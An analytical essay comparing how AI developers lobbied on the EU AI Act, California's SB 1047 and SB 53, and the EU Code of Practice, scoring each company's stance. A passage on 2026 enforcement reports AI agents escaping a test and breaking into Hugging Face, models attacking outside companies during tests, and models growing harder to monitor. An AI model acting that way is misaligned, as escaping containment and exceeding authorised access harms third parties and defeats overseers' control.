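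ChatGPT reopened the debate over the AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) counted 277 meetings on AI that members of Parliament registered up to mid-October 2023, of which 185 were with companies and trade associations. The busiest month was March, when Parliament's negotiators proposed treating ChatGPT and similar systems as high-risk. The Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying and draws harsh conclusions from these figures, but it also obtained the companies' position papers from the Swedish government, which are good evidence of what the companies wanted.

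The papers date from the trilogue, the closed negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission that began in June 2023. Parliament wanted providers of foundation models to show the authorities that they had dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to involve independent experts. Google asked legislators to regulate only the most capable models, and only when they were deployed for high-risk uses. Meta sent member states a 134-page table that put its own wording for dozens of articles next to the three institutions' versions. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta also sought exemptions for open-source systems. Google, Microsoft and Meta all objected to disclosing copyrighted training material and to reporting on environmental impact.

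Microsoft's requests are hard to reconcile with its blueprint. In Washington it had proposed that outside experts test models before release and that developers notify a regulator before large training runs. In Brussels it asked legislators to remove the references to independent experts and to exempt foundation models that were not yet on the market. The two schemes differed in scope, since Microsoft's licences were for a few extremely capable models and Parliament's rules covered every foundation model, but Microsoft could have asked to keep the outside check for the most capable ones.

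The Observatory cites a Stanford study which found that providers largely failed to meet Parliament's proposed requirements, especially on copyrighted data and energy use. Because these duties would have required real changes, the AI Act was a better test of the companies than the Senate hearing. The safety-branded developers did not stand out. OpenAI and Google sought to reduce their obligations, as Meta did, and all three score −1. The newly founded xAI took no public position.

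### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the final deal

The last major push came from European governments. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was a co-founding adviser to Mistral, which started in May 2023 and quickly raised €105 million. He wrote that the rules for foundation models would effectively ban European language models. He also helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned of disproportionate compliance costs and liability. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* credits him with a key role in turning the French government against regulating foundation models.

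In October 2023 French, German and Italian officials met representatives of the technology industry, and the German economy minister, Robert Habeck, afterwards called for "innovation-friendly regulation" of general-purpose AI. Germany had its own model developer, Aleph Alpha, and so had a similar reason to France, home of Mistral, to want light rules. Habeck's remark doesn't show how much Aleph Alpha influenced his position, and there is stronger evidence that Mistral influenced the French government.

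Negotiators reached a deal on the Act in December 2023 after 36 hours of talks. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* complains that negotiators severely weakened most of the binding duties on general-purpose AI and left important safeguards to a voluntary Code of Practice. The Act still places duties on providers of general-purpose models, backed by fines. In *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) regard the Act's approach as a significant shift towards regulating before harm occurs, though they question how enforceable it is.

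### Whether Anthropic stayed out

The claim that Anthropic did not lobby on the EU AI Act while its competitors tried to weaken it rests mainly on the Future of Life Institute's evidence sheet, which describes lobbying by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta and lists "N/A" for Anthropic. If the claim is true, it would set Anthropic apart from OpenAI and Google.

That entry is weak evidence. The sheet also has "N/A" for Anthropic on New York's RAISE Act, which Jack Clark criticized, so the label doesn't necessarily mean that the company did nothing. The documents journalists and campaigners obtained cover only some channels, such as registered meetings and papers sent to particular governments. A company could have lobbied through a trade association or in an unrecorded conversation. Anthropic therefore gets 0 for silence on the AI Act.

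### Would licences have protected the incumbents?

Critics of licensing suspected OpenAI and Microsoft of trying to shut out competitors, partly because the fixed costs of a licence would take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If testing, security and staff for a licence cost $10 million a year, that would be 0.05% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue and 20% for one with $50 million. A new company might also run out of money while it waited for approval. Established developers would have helped to write the rules, since Microsoft offered governments its expertise to define the threshold and requirements for a licence. Microsoft also operated large data centres, so it could have sold licensed computing power to its rivals.

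OpenAI and Microsoft answered that small companies would not need a licence. Altman wanted to require one only above a capability threshold, and the superintelligence post exempted smaller companies and open-source projects below it. Microsoft said it wanted to regulate only the few models at the frontier, not the "rich ecosystem of AI models". It also expected that developers could choose among several licensed data centres or build their own.

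The threshold would protect companies that stay small, but not those trying to catch up. A challenger like Mistral could need a licence as soon as its models became good enough to compete, perhaps long before it had the revenue to pay for one. A fixed threshold for computing power would make this worse, because more companies would cross it each year as chips became cheaper. However, established developers would reach any threshold first, and being refused a licence would affect their most valuable products.

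The lobbying in Brussels also counts against the theory that large developers wanted regulation as a barrier to competitors. Google, Microsoft and Meta tried to weaken Parliament's rules for foundation models, even though the rules would also have burdened Mistral, probably more heavily for its size. They may have welcomed a barrier only if they could help design it. A licence's effect on challengers would have depended mostly on its threshold, and neither Altman nor Microsoft proposed a numerical one.

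## California's SB 1047 in 2024

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, which would have put legal duties on companies training the largest AI models. Unlike the licensing ideas of 2023, the bill came close to becoming law, so developers had a specific text to support or oppose. The state Senate passed an early version 32 to 1 in May. Both houses passed the final version in late August, which left the decision to Governor Newsom.

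### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", which until 2027 meant models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a computing cost above $100 million. A company that fine-tuned (further trained) an existing covered model also counted as a developer if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency could change the thresholds for operations but not the dollar amounts. In June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated that the main threshold was roughly ten times the computing power used to train any existing model.

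The bill dealt with "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer had to take these steps:

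1. Before training, it had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. This is the bill's name for a safety framework. The developer had to follow the protocol and publish a redacted copy.
2. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
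3. After release, a senior officer had to send the Attorney General a signed statement of compliance every year. The company also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours.
4. From 2026 it had to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report.

The shutdown requirement covered only training and the copies a developer controlled, which made it narrower than many critics claimed. Meta would not have needed a way to switch off a model that other people had downloaded. Large data centres would have had to be able to shut down a customer's computing resources, and to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

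The Attorney General could fine a developer if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model whose computing power cost $100 million, that was $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction ordering a developer to do or stop doing something over any violation, even before any harm occurred.

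If harm did occur, liability would depend mainly on whether the developer had taken reasonable care. A court could consider the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of developers with similar models. Anthropic defended this kind of liability by contrasting AI developers with laptop manufacturers. Courts don't blame a manufacturer when a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, because the manufacturer can't prevent it. Anthropic argued that AI developers have a duty to try, because they can train their models to refuse.

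With its ban on dangerous releases and its liability for harm, the bill was at level 3 on the bindingness scale.

### What the August amendments removed

Wiener amended the bill in mid-August, as it left the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, lists the changes. He was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which sponsored the bill, so he had a reason to present them as sensible adjustments. They removed:

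- fines for violations that caused no harm and no imminent threat
- the Frontier Model Division, a new regulator that would have issued safety guidance and accredited auditors
- the penalty of perjury for false certifications
- a rule that developers and cloud companies publish uniform prices
- the explicit mention of shutdown and deletion of a model as court remedies

The amendments also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout. Developers would have had to act as a sensible developer would, the usual standard in American negligence law, rather than give assurance that their models were safe enough. Other changes made the bill stricter by requiring developers to publish their protocols, instead of sending them only to the regulator, and by having the state write binding rules for auditors.

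The auditor's power also shrank over the summer. The version that the Assembly committee analysed in June would have required developers to get an accredited auditor's certificate before releasing a model, starting in 2028. The final bill started audits two years earlier but dropped the certificate, so an auditor could criticize a release but not delay it.

The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog complained in *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* that the bill now had "a little less teeth". Some opponents were also dissatisfied. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), members of Congress acknowledged that the bill had become more flexible and clearer but still saw substantial problems with its basic design.

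### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI opposed the bill more strongly than the other four developers. On 21 August, after the amendments, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, sent Wiener a letter with the subject line "OPPOSE" that requested no amendments. OpenAI (2024) argued that weapons risks are a matter of national security, which federal agencies have the expertise to handle, and that states would compete with those agencies for scarce specialists. It also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California.

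Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized any specific provision, according to Longterm Wiki's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*. He was nearly right, because although OpenAI objected to state bodies enforcing safety protocols, it did not explain what was wrong with the protocols, audits or liability rules. Its letter scores −2 on the stance scale.

OpenAI's case depended on federal rules being a realistic alternative. The company named three bills in Congress that it supported. The first would have given congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that worked on testing and standards. The second would have widened access to AI research resources, and the third would have funded AI education. As OpenAI described them, none of the bills would have required it to do anything. OpenAI did not mention the licensing framework that Senators Blumenthal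 and Hawley had released a year earlier, which would have imposed requirements on it.

A binding federal law was not close either. CalMatters reported in August 2024 that Congress had not acted on President Biden's call to regulate AI, and that the Republican platform promised to repeal his executive order on AI. Anthropic wrote to Newsom the same day OpenAI sent its letter, agreeing that federal rules might be best in theory but worrying that Congress would not act in time. In practice, OpenAI was asking for a period of unknown length with no binding law on catastrophic risk.

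SB 1047 also left room for Congress, since it stated that it would not apply where federal law preempted it. The bill required the state's safety guidance and audit rules to be consistent with guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute. OpenAI had a fair point about expertise, because California had no agency with experience of weapons risks. But the company could have asked for a larger federal role in the bill instead of opposing it outright.

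Google registered "oppose unless amended". CalMatters reported that Google's letter to lawmakers claimed the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". Meta registered only "concerns", but its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote to Wiener in June that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California" and discourage the release of open models such as Llama. Both companies score −1, in Meta's case because of Sherman's letter rather than its registered position.

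Meta had a stronger argument than Google or OpenAI that the bill would burden it more than its rivals. Once Meta publishes a model's weights, it can't monitor how people use the model or cut them off, as a closed developer can. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had noted that the original developer would remain responsible for a model that someone else fine-tuned below the bill's threshold, and doubted that anyone could guarantee such a model's safety. The switch to a reasonable care standard eased this problem, as did a clarification that developers were responsible only for harms their models caused or materially enabled, but some extra burden on Meta would have remained.

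### Anthropic's requested amendments

Anthropic registered a position of "support if amended" on 23 July. Anthropic (2024) promised to support the bill if legislators made all its requested changes, said it might or might not if they made only some, and declined to support the existing text. It wanted the bill to hold companies responsible after a catastrophe and to drop most enforcement of safety standards beforehand, arguing that nobody yet knew the best practices. Anthropic's own leaders had spent months drafting its Responsible Scaling Policy, and applying it to a first product launch still exposed many ambiguities.

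The letter contained 15 requests. The second column below shows how each compares with the final bill, and the third gives an assessment of what the change did, or would have done.

| Anthropic's request | In the final bill? | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Before harm, enforce only against missing or ignored protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophe | Partly: fines need harm or an imminent threat, but injunctions can enforce any duty | Less binding |
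| Count the quality of a protocol in judging reasonable care | Yes | Better designed |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Partly: another agency takes over guidance and audit rules | Less binding, though simpler |
| Drop uniform pricing | Yes | Better designed |
| Drop identity checks on data centre customers | No | Less binding, for cloud companies |
| Protect whistleblowers only when they report false statements or breaches of the protocol | No | Less binding |
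| Relax the demand for exact, repeatable test plans | Partly: developers record tests before release instead of before training | Better designed |
| Make clear that outsiders may test a model before the required tests are complete | Yes | Better designed |
| Remove perjury and criminal penalties | Yes | Slightly less binding |
| Exclude US military and intelligence operations, and the vague "other grave harms", from critical harms | No, apart from an exemption for conflicts with federal contracts | Clearer but narrower |
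| Publish a redacted protocol and keep a copy for five years | Yes | Better designed |
| Take contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Partly: they stay in, but can use the developer's reporting process | Less binding |
| Let fine-tuning create a new model only above $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | Partly: $10 million, plus a computing threshold | Better designed |
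| Lock up a dangerous model's weights instead of deleting them | Partly: the bill no longer names deletion as a remedy | Less drastic |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents instead of 72 hours | No | Less binding |

Legislators fully adopted five of Anthropic's requests, partly adopted six and rejected four. This fits Anthropic's description of the result as halfway between its version and the original. Legislators adopted, at least in part, all six requests that would improve the bill's design, and rejected three of the seven that would make it less binding. Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024), but others had made some of the same complaints. For example, startup founders had also attacked the perjury provision.

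The request about enforcement mattered most. Anthropic reasonably worried that inexperienced officials would require the wrong tests and that the industry would be stuck with them. But compensation after the fact does little for people who have died, and liability is a weak deterrent against the largest disasters, because a company worth $10 billion can't lose more than that even if its model does $100 billion in damage.

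In one respect, Anthropic's version was stricter than the bill legislators passed. It would still have allowed enforcement against companies that failed to publish a protocol or lied about it, even before any harm occurred. Under the final text, the Attorney General could generally have fined a company for a missing protocol only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat, and would otherwise have had to seek an injunction.

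Anthropic's whistleblower request is harder to defend. In June, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google had warned in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal acts, while many AI risks are not yet regulated. The final bill therefore protected employees who reported a dangerous model even if their employer had broken no law. Anthropic's proposal would have given no new protection to employees whose company complied with its own inadequate protocol. Anthropic feared that spurious complaints would leak trade secrets. CalMatters found that Google, Meta and Microsoft said little about these provisions in their letters, so on this point Anthropic, the developer with the strongest safety branding, asked to weaken the bill more than they did.

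Anthropic's July letter scores 0 because the company wanted to keep liability for catastrophes, which would have left the bill at level 3. Anthropic also wanted to remove much of the state's power to act before a catastrophe, which the score does not reflect.

### Two readings of the August letter

On 21 August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that Anthropic was not certain of this (Anthropic, 2024). Observers have disagreed since about whether the letter expressed support for the bill.

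The case for reading the letter as support starts with that sentence, which few companies would write about a bill they wanted to fail. Anthropic also called the cost of compliance feasible and praised the compulsory protocols and the link between a company's protocol and its liability. It sent the letter to the governor, the one person who could veto the bill, before the Assembly had voted and while OpenAI and the trade associations were opposing it. THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reported that Anthropic had "announced its support" with some reservations, and other readers took the letter the same way.

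Those who read Anthropic's August letter as neutral point to its subject line, which gave only the bill's number and Wiener's name. In July Anthropic had written "SUPPORT IF AMENDED" after the number, and OpenAI wrote "OPPOSE". Companies that lobby a legislature know that staff sort letters by such labels, so Anthropic probably left the label out deliberately. The letter's text also fits a neutral reading, since Amodei offered the pros and cons "in the hopes of helping to inform your decision" and never asked Newsom to sign. He listed remaining worries about audits, injunctions and the provisions that legislators had left unchanged. After the Assembly vote, Anthropic declined to comment beyond pointing to the letter, according to TechYes.

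Anthropic's later remarks also lean towards neutrality. When it endorsed SB 53, the bill's successor, in 2025, Anthropic referred to "the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". That description fits the July version of SB 1047 better than the one Newsom received, because legislators had by then removed much of what Anthropic called prescriptive.

Anthropic's letter to Governor Newsom assessed the bill favourably but did not endorse it, so it scores +1 on the scale. It was more than neutral because a governor looking for a reason to sign could have quoted it, and because the law would have exposed Anthropic to audits and liability that its own policy did not. But the wording also protected the company. If Newsom signed, Anthropic could say it had favoured the bill, and if he refused, it had not asked him for anything. A company that mainly wanted to stay on good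 terms with both sides might have written a similar letter.

### Musk and the employees

Elon Musk posted on X on 26 August, two days before the Assembly vote, that California should probably pass the bill. He described this as a tough call and mentioned his long support for regulating AI. xAI itself took no position, so it scores 0. The post is still of some interest because xAI had not yet published a safety framework and would have had to change more than Anthropic. But the bill would also have burdened OpenAI, which Musk was suing at the time.

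On 9 September more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI sent Newsom an open letter asking him to sign the bill. They wrote that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, and that companies could feasibly test for these risks and add reasonable safeguards. The signatories were a small, self-selected group who could not commit their employers, and the former employees risked less by signing than the current ones. But they knew from working at these companies how such testing is done, so their judgement that the duties were feasible is more useful than their general support for the bill.

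### The trade associations and the veto

The trade associations opposed the bill before and after its amendments. In May, a coalition argued in a letter published by SIIA (2024), a software industry association, that the federal government should deal with the issue. In June, the Assembly committee listed the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress among the opponents. In August, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the requirements premature and said they duplicated federal efforts, which were then largely voluntary.

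The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) told Assembly members that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill. The Chamber's coalition then asked Newsom for a veto, in a letter that objected to liability "regardless of culpability" (California Chamber of Commerce, 2024). That was wrong about the final text, under which a developer that took reasonable care did not breach its main duties. NetChoice (2024), another industry group, objected that the harms were theoretical and that nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties. This was true, but the bill concerned models much larger than those in use, so the record of existing models could not settle whether it was needed.

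Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. According to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*, his main objection was that the bill selected models by size and cost instead of by how risky their use was. It would not cover small models in high-risk settings but would impose strict rules on large models doing harmless work.

The first half of this objection is fair, because a cheap model could become dangerous and the agency could not lower the $100 million threshold. The second half is weaker, because a general-purpose model has many uses and the setting in which a company deploys it is a poor guide to the risk of catastrophic misuse. The bill used cost as a rough stand-in for capability, which had the advantage of exempting small companies.

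Newsom vetoed the bill, as OpenAI wanted, but for different reasons. He objected to its size threshold, which OpenAI had not complained about, and he rejected the idea that California had no role in addressing these risks. He wrote in his veto message that the state might have to act alone if Congress did not. He then assembled a group of academics and industry experts to recommend an approach, and Wiener drew on their advice for SB 53.

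## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in 2025

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the EU already had a binding law on general-purpose models, the AI Act. It described developers' duties only in broad terms, and the Code of Practice adds the detail. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from over 1,000 companies, academics and campaigners, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the Act's duties for these models began to apply.

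### How the Code relates to the Act

Signing the Code is voluntary, but every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must obey the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes three chapters. The transparency chapter gives developers a standard form for documenting their models. The copyright chapter covers the copyright policy that the Act requires. *AI Act*, a guide by the French law firm UGGC Avocats, lists the main copyright measures, including respecting rights holders' opt-outs, preventing a model from producing infringing content and handling complaints.

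Those two chapters apply to all developers of general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning that the models are very capable or could affect the whole EU market. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold, poses systemic risk, and the Commission can designate others. Open-weight models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk, so Meta has no general exemption.

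A signatory can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and focuses its enforcement on whether they keep to the Code. UGGC Avocats calls this a presumption of compliance, which is a little too strong, because the Act grants that presumption only to companies that follow formal European standards. The Act lets the Commission take a company's commitments under the Code into account when setting a fine.

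A company that doesn't sign the Code has to prove its compliance in another way. In its FAQ, the European Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing the company's measures with those in the Code. It also warns that such companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. The Code therefore affects how Meta has to show compliance, even though Meta rejected it.

Signatories can leave the Code at any time, and the Commission promised to treat them as acting in good faith if they needed time to carry out every commitment. On the bindingness scale, the Code alone would be at level 0. The Act's rules for models with systemic risk are at level 3, because the Commission can restrict a model or take it off the market, but developers don't need permission to release one.

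### What the safety chapter requires

A signatory first writes a safety framework and gives it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The framework must state in advance what level of risk the company would consider unacceptable. For each model, the company then examines at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm could be, and compares the result with its own limits. If the risk is too high, it must add safeguards, withhold the model, or withdraw it. It reports all this to the AI Office by the time it releases the model.

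The company chooses the limits itself, as it does under a voluntary framework, but a regulator can read its reasoning, ask for more evidence and test the model.

The security commitments are meant to stop outsiders and insiders from stealing a model's weights, so they end for a model once its developer has published the weights. This part of the chapter is therefore lighter for companies that release open models than for closed developers, which have to protect their weights for as long as they hold them.

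The deadlines for a first report on a serious incident depend on the harm:

| Incident | Deadline after the company learns of the model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

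Most of these deadlines are stricter than the 15 days Anthropic had asked California to allow in every case under SB 1047.

The chapter also requires outside evaluators, as well as the company's own staff, to test a model. A company can skip the outside testing if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if the company searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception could become a loophole if companies set the qualifications too high or start looking too late.

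### Who signed, and what they said

Kroet (2025) reported that the Commission announced the code's signatories on 1 August 2025, and that 26 companies were among the first to sign. Each date below is that of the company's own announcement unless marked as the Commission's.

| Company | Date in 2025 | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11 July | All three chapters |
| Meta | 18 July | Refused |
| Anthropic | 21 July | All three chapters |
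| Google | 30 July | All three chapters |
| xAI | 31 July | Safety and security chapter only |
| Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral | 1 August (Commission's list) | All three chapters |

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on LinkedIn that the company would not sign the Code. He wrote that Europe was on the wrong path with AI, that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and that some of its measures went far beyond the AI Act. He also pointed to a letter in which more than 40 large European businesses had asked the Commission to pause the Act. Like them, he feared that overreach would slow the development of frontier models in Europe and hurt European companies that build on them.

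Kaplan didn't name a measure that went too far, so his complaint is hard to check, but outside testing would have been a fair example. The Act requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk, but its operative text doesn't say outsiders must do it. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described outside testing as a duty under the Act itself. If the Commission reads the Act that way, a voluntary commitment has in effect become compulsory for companies that never accepted it. That may be good for safety, but it supports Meta's claim that the Code stretches the law.

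xAI said that it supported AI safety and would sign the safety chapter. It called other parts of the Act and the Code profoundly harmful to innovation, and the copyright provisions an overreach. Google signed everything but published similar worries. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, wrote that departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets could hold back European AI. He did not object to assessing models for catastrophic risk.

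Anthropic gave the warmest endorsement, saying the Code advanced transparency, safety and accountability, and that the frameworks it required built on Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI also welcomed the Code, but used its announcement to argue that Europe, after a long focus on regulation, should now focus on building AI.

The large developers' positions are unchanged on the European Commission's list of September 2026, with xAI listed under the safety chapter alone and Meta not listed. The number of full signatories fell from 28 in April to 21 in September. Eight small organisations, none of them frontier developers, disappeared from the list and one joined. The list does not include reasons for the changes.

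### What a signature reveals

A company's signature on the Code is weak evidence that it wants binding safety rules. The Act was already law, so signing could not affect whether it passed (p was zero in the costly-signal formula), and companies had to comply whether or not they signed. They could only choose how to comply. Suppose following the Code would cost a company €20 million a year, while its own approach would cost €15 million plus €10 million for the gap analysis, the extra requests from the AI Office and the lawyers to deal with both. A company that cared only about profit would sign and save €5 million a year.

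Mistral's decision to sign, for example, evidently did not depend on enthusiasm for the rules or a strong public record on safety. It had lobbied against the Act's rules for foundation models, and in July 2025 it joined the businesses asking for a pause, only weeks before it was listed as a signatory. It then received a failing grade in the summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index. Mistral has no published safety framework, but this isn't necessarily a breach, because the Code's safety chapter requires signatories to give their framework to the AI Office and to publish a summary only where this helps to manage the risk.

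A refusal is more informative than a signature, since Meta gave up the easier route and accepted the prospect of closer scrutiny. Meta may have thought the Code's commitments too vague, or unsuitable for models that it can't monitor after release, or it may have wanted to encourage political opposition to the Act. Any of these reasons would explain the refusal without implying that Meta is indifferent to catastrophic risk. Still, Meta could have objected to the copyright rules and signed the safety chapter, as xAI did, but it declined.

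xAI's choice therefore suggests that copyright was its main objection. The safety chapter was probably the more demanding of the two for a company that had published only a draft safety framework, so xAI did not simply pick the cheapest part. Opting out of the other chapters saved it less than it might seem, because the Act still requires a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The signature is modest evidence in xAI's favour, and better than Musk's personal post about SB 1047.

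On the stance scale, Anthropic and OpenAI score +2 because they endorsed the Code in their own names. Google scores +1 because it had reservations, xAI scores +1 for signing the safety chapter, and Meta scores −2. Signing added little to any company's burden and may have reduced it.

The signatures match the branding ranking, with the top three developers signing in full, xAI signing in part and Meta refusing. If these five outcomes had been assigned at random, they would have matched the ranking one time in 20, or one time in ten if the uncertain order of xAI and Meta is ignored. But Amazon, Microsoft and IBM also signed in full without making severe harm central to their identity, and IBM had opposed Altman's licensing idea in 2023. Large companies that sell AI to businesses had a commercial reason to want legal certainty in Europe, whatever they thought of the risks.

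### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office could advise developers but not punish them. According to EUbusiness, it planned to work closely with providers, especially those that followed the Code. But in March 2026, an official said that some smaller developers had been forthcoming while larger ones hesitated to share information, even for the compulsory summary of training data (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The official named no company, but the complaint probably included some signatories, since most of the large developers had signed the Code in full.

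The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, commission independent evaluations with access to source code, and impose fines, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. It can't use these powers on models that were on the market before August 2025 until August 2027.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, which can't be right because Euractiv reported them on 26 August.

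Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* described two groups of requests. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevented model theft, what access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored models after release. More than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with the copyright rules. Virkkunen said the Commission had not questioned every provider, because it had been in close contact with some for months.

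The requests came soon after agents running on two OpenAI models escaped from a test in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic also admitted that its models had attacked outside companies during tests. In October, Virkkunen confirmed that the Commission had sent binding requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

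Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. It was not yet one in the narrower legal sense. Virkkunen told ECO in November that requests for information come first and that the Commission could still open investigations.

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred, which of them affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Virkkunen told ECO that both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. A reporting deadline that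 starts when a company learns of an incident is of little use in such cases.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because the models were still in testing and some argue that it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* replied that the Commission would not enforce the rules during tests, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, say that the rules do not cover research, testing or development, according to The New Indian Express's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. No court has decided the question. If the narrower reading is right, the Commission can't punish a developer for some of the most dangerous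 failures until the model is on the market.

The AI Office also has only about 125 staff, which Benifei considers far too few. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, European safety groups and researchers ask the EU to check developers' claims about computing power and test results independently, because the strictest duties depend on what developers report about themselves.

The Commission has shown no public sign so far of treating Meta more harshly for refusing to sign. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two American companies that Virkkunen named as recipients, had signed in full. According to Punto Informatico, she also cited incidents at Meta and Google DeepMind, but the Commission has announced no separate step against either under the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The warning to companies outside the Code may have had some effect on the Chinese firms, since well-known Chinese developers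 such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are not listed as signatories.

Meta may be facing questions in private, since the Commission has not published the full list of recipients and Meta did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether it had received a request. The Commission announced one request, on 2 December 2026, about apps that create fake nude images. That request also went to Google and Apple, and the Commission sent it under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*.

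## California's SB 53 in 2025

The experts Newsom consulted after vetoing SB 1047 recommended an approach called "trust but verify". SB 53, Wiener's second bill, requires much of the disclosure they wanted, but legislators removed its requirement for outside audits over the summer. The Senate approved the final bill 29 to 8 on 13 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

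### What the law requires

The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has two thresholds. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The revenue of companies under common control is combined, so xAI's small revenue alone doesn't exempt it from the heavier duties.

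A large frontier developer has to:

- publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must explain how the company sets risk thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside evaluators, protects its weights and manages the risks of models it uses internally.
- publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model, with summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement. The company can include this in its system card, the document that developers usually publish with a model.
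- report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.
- send the same office confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.
- give employees who work on these risks an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not retaliate if they report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities.

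Frontier developers with less revenue don't need a framework, but they must still report incidents, protect whistleblowers and publish basic information about each model.

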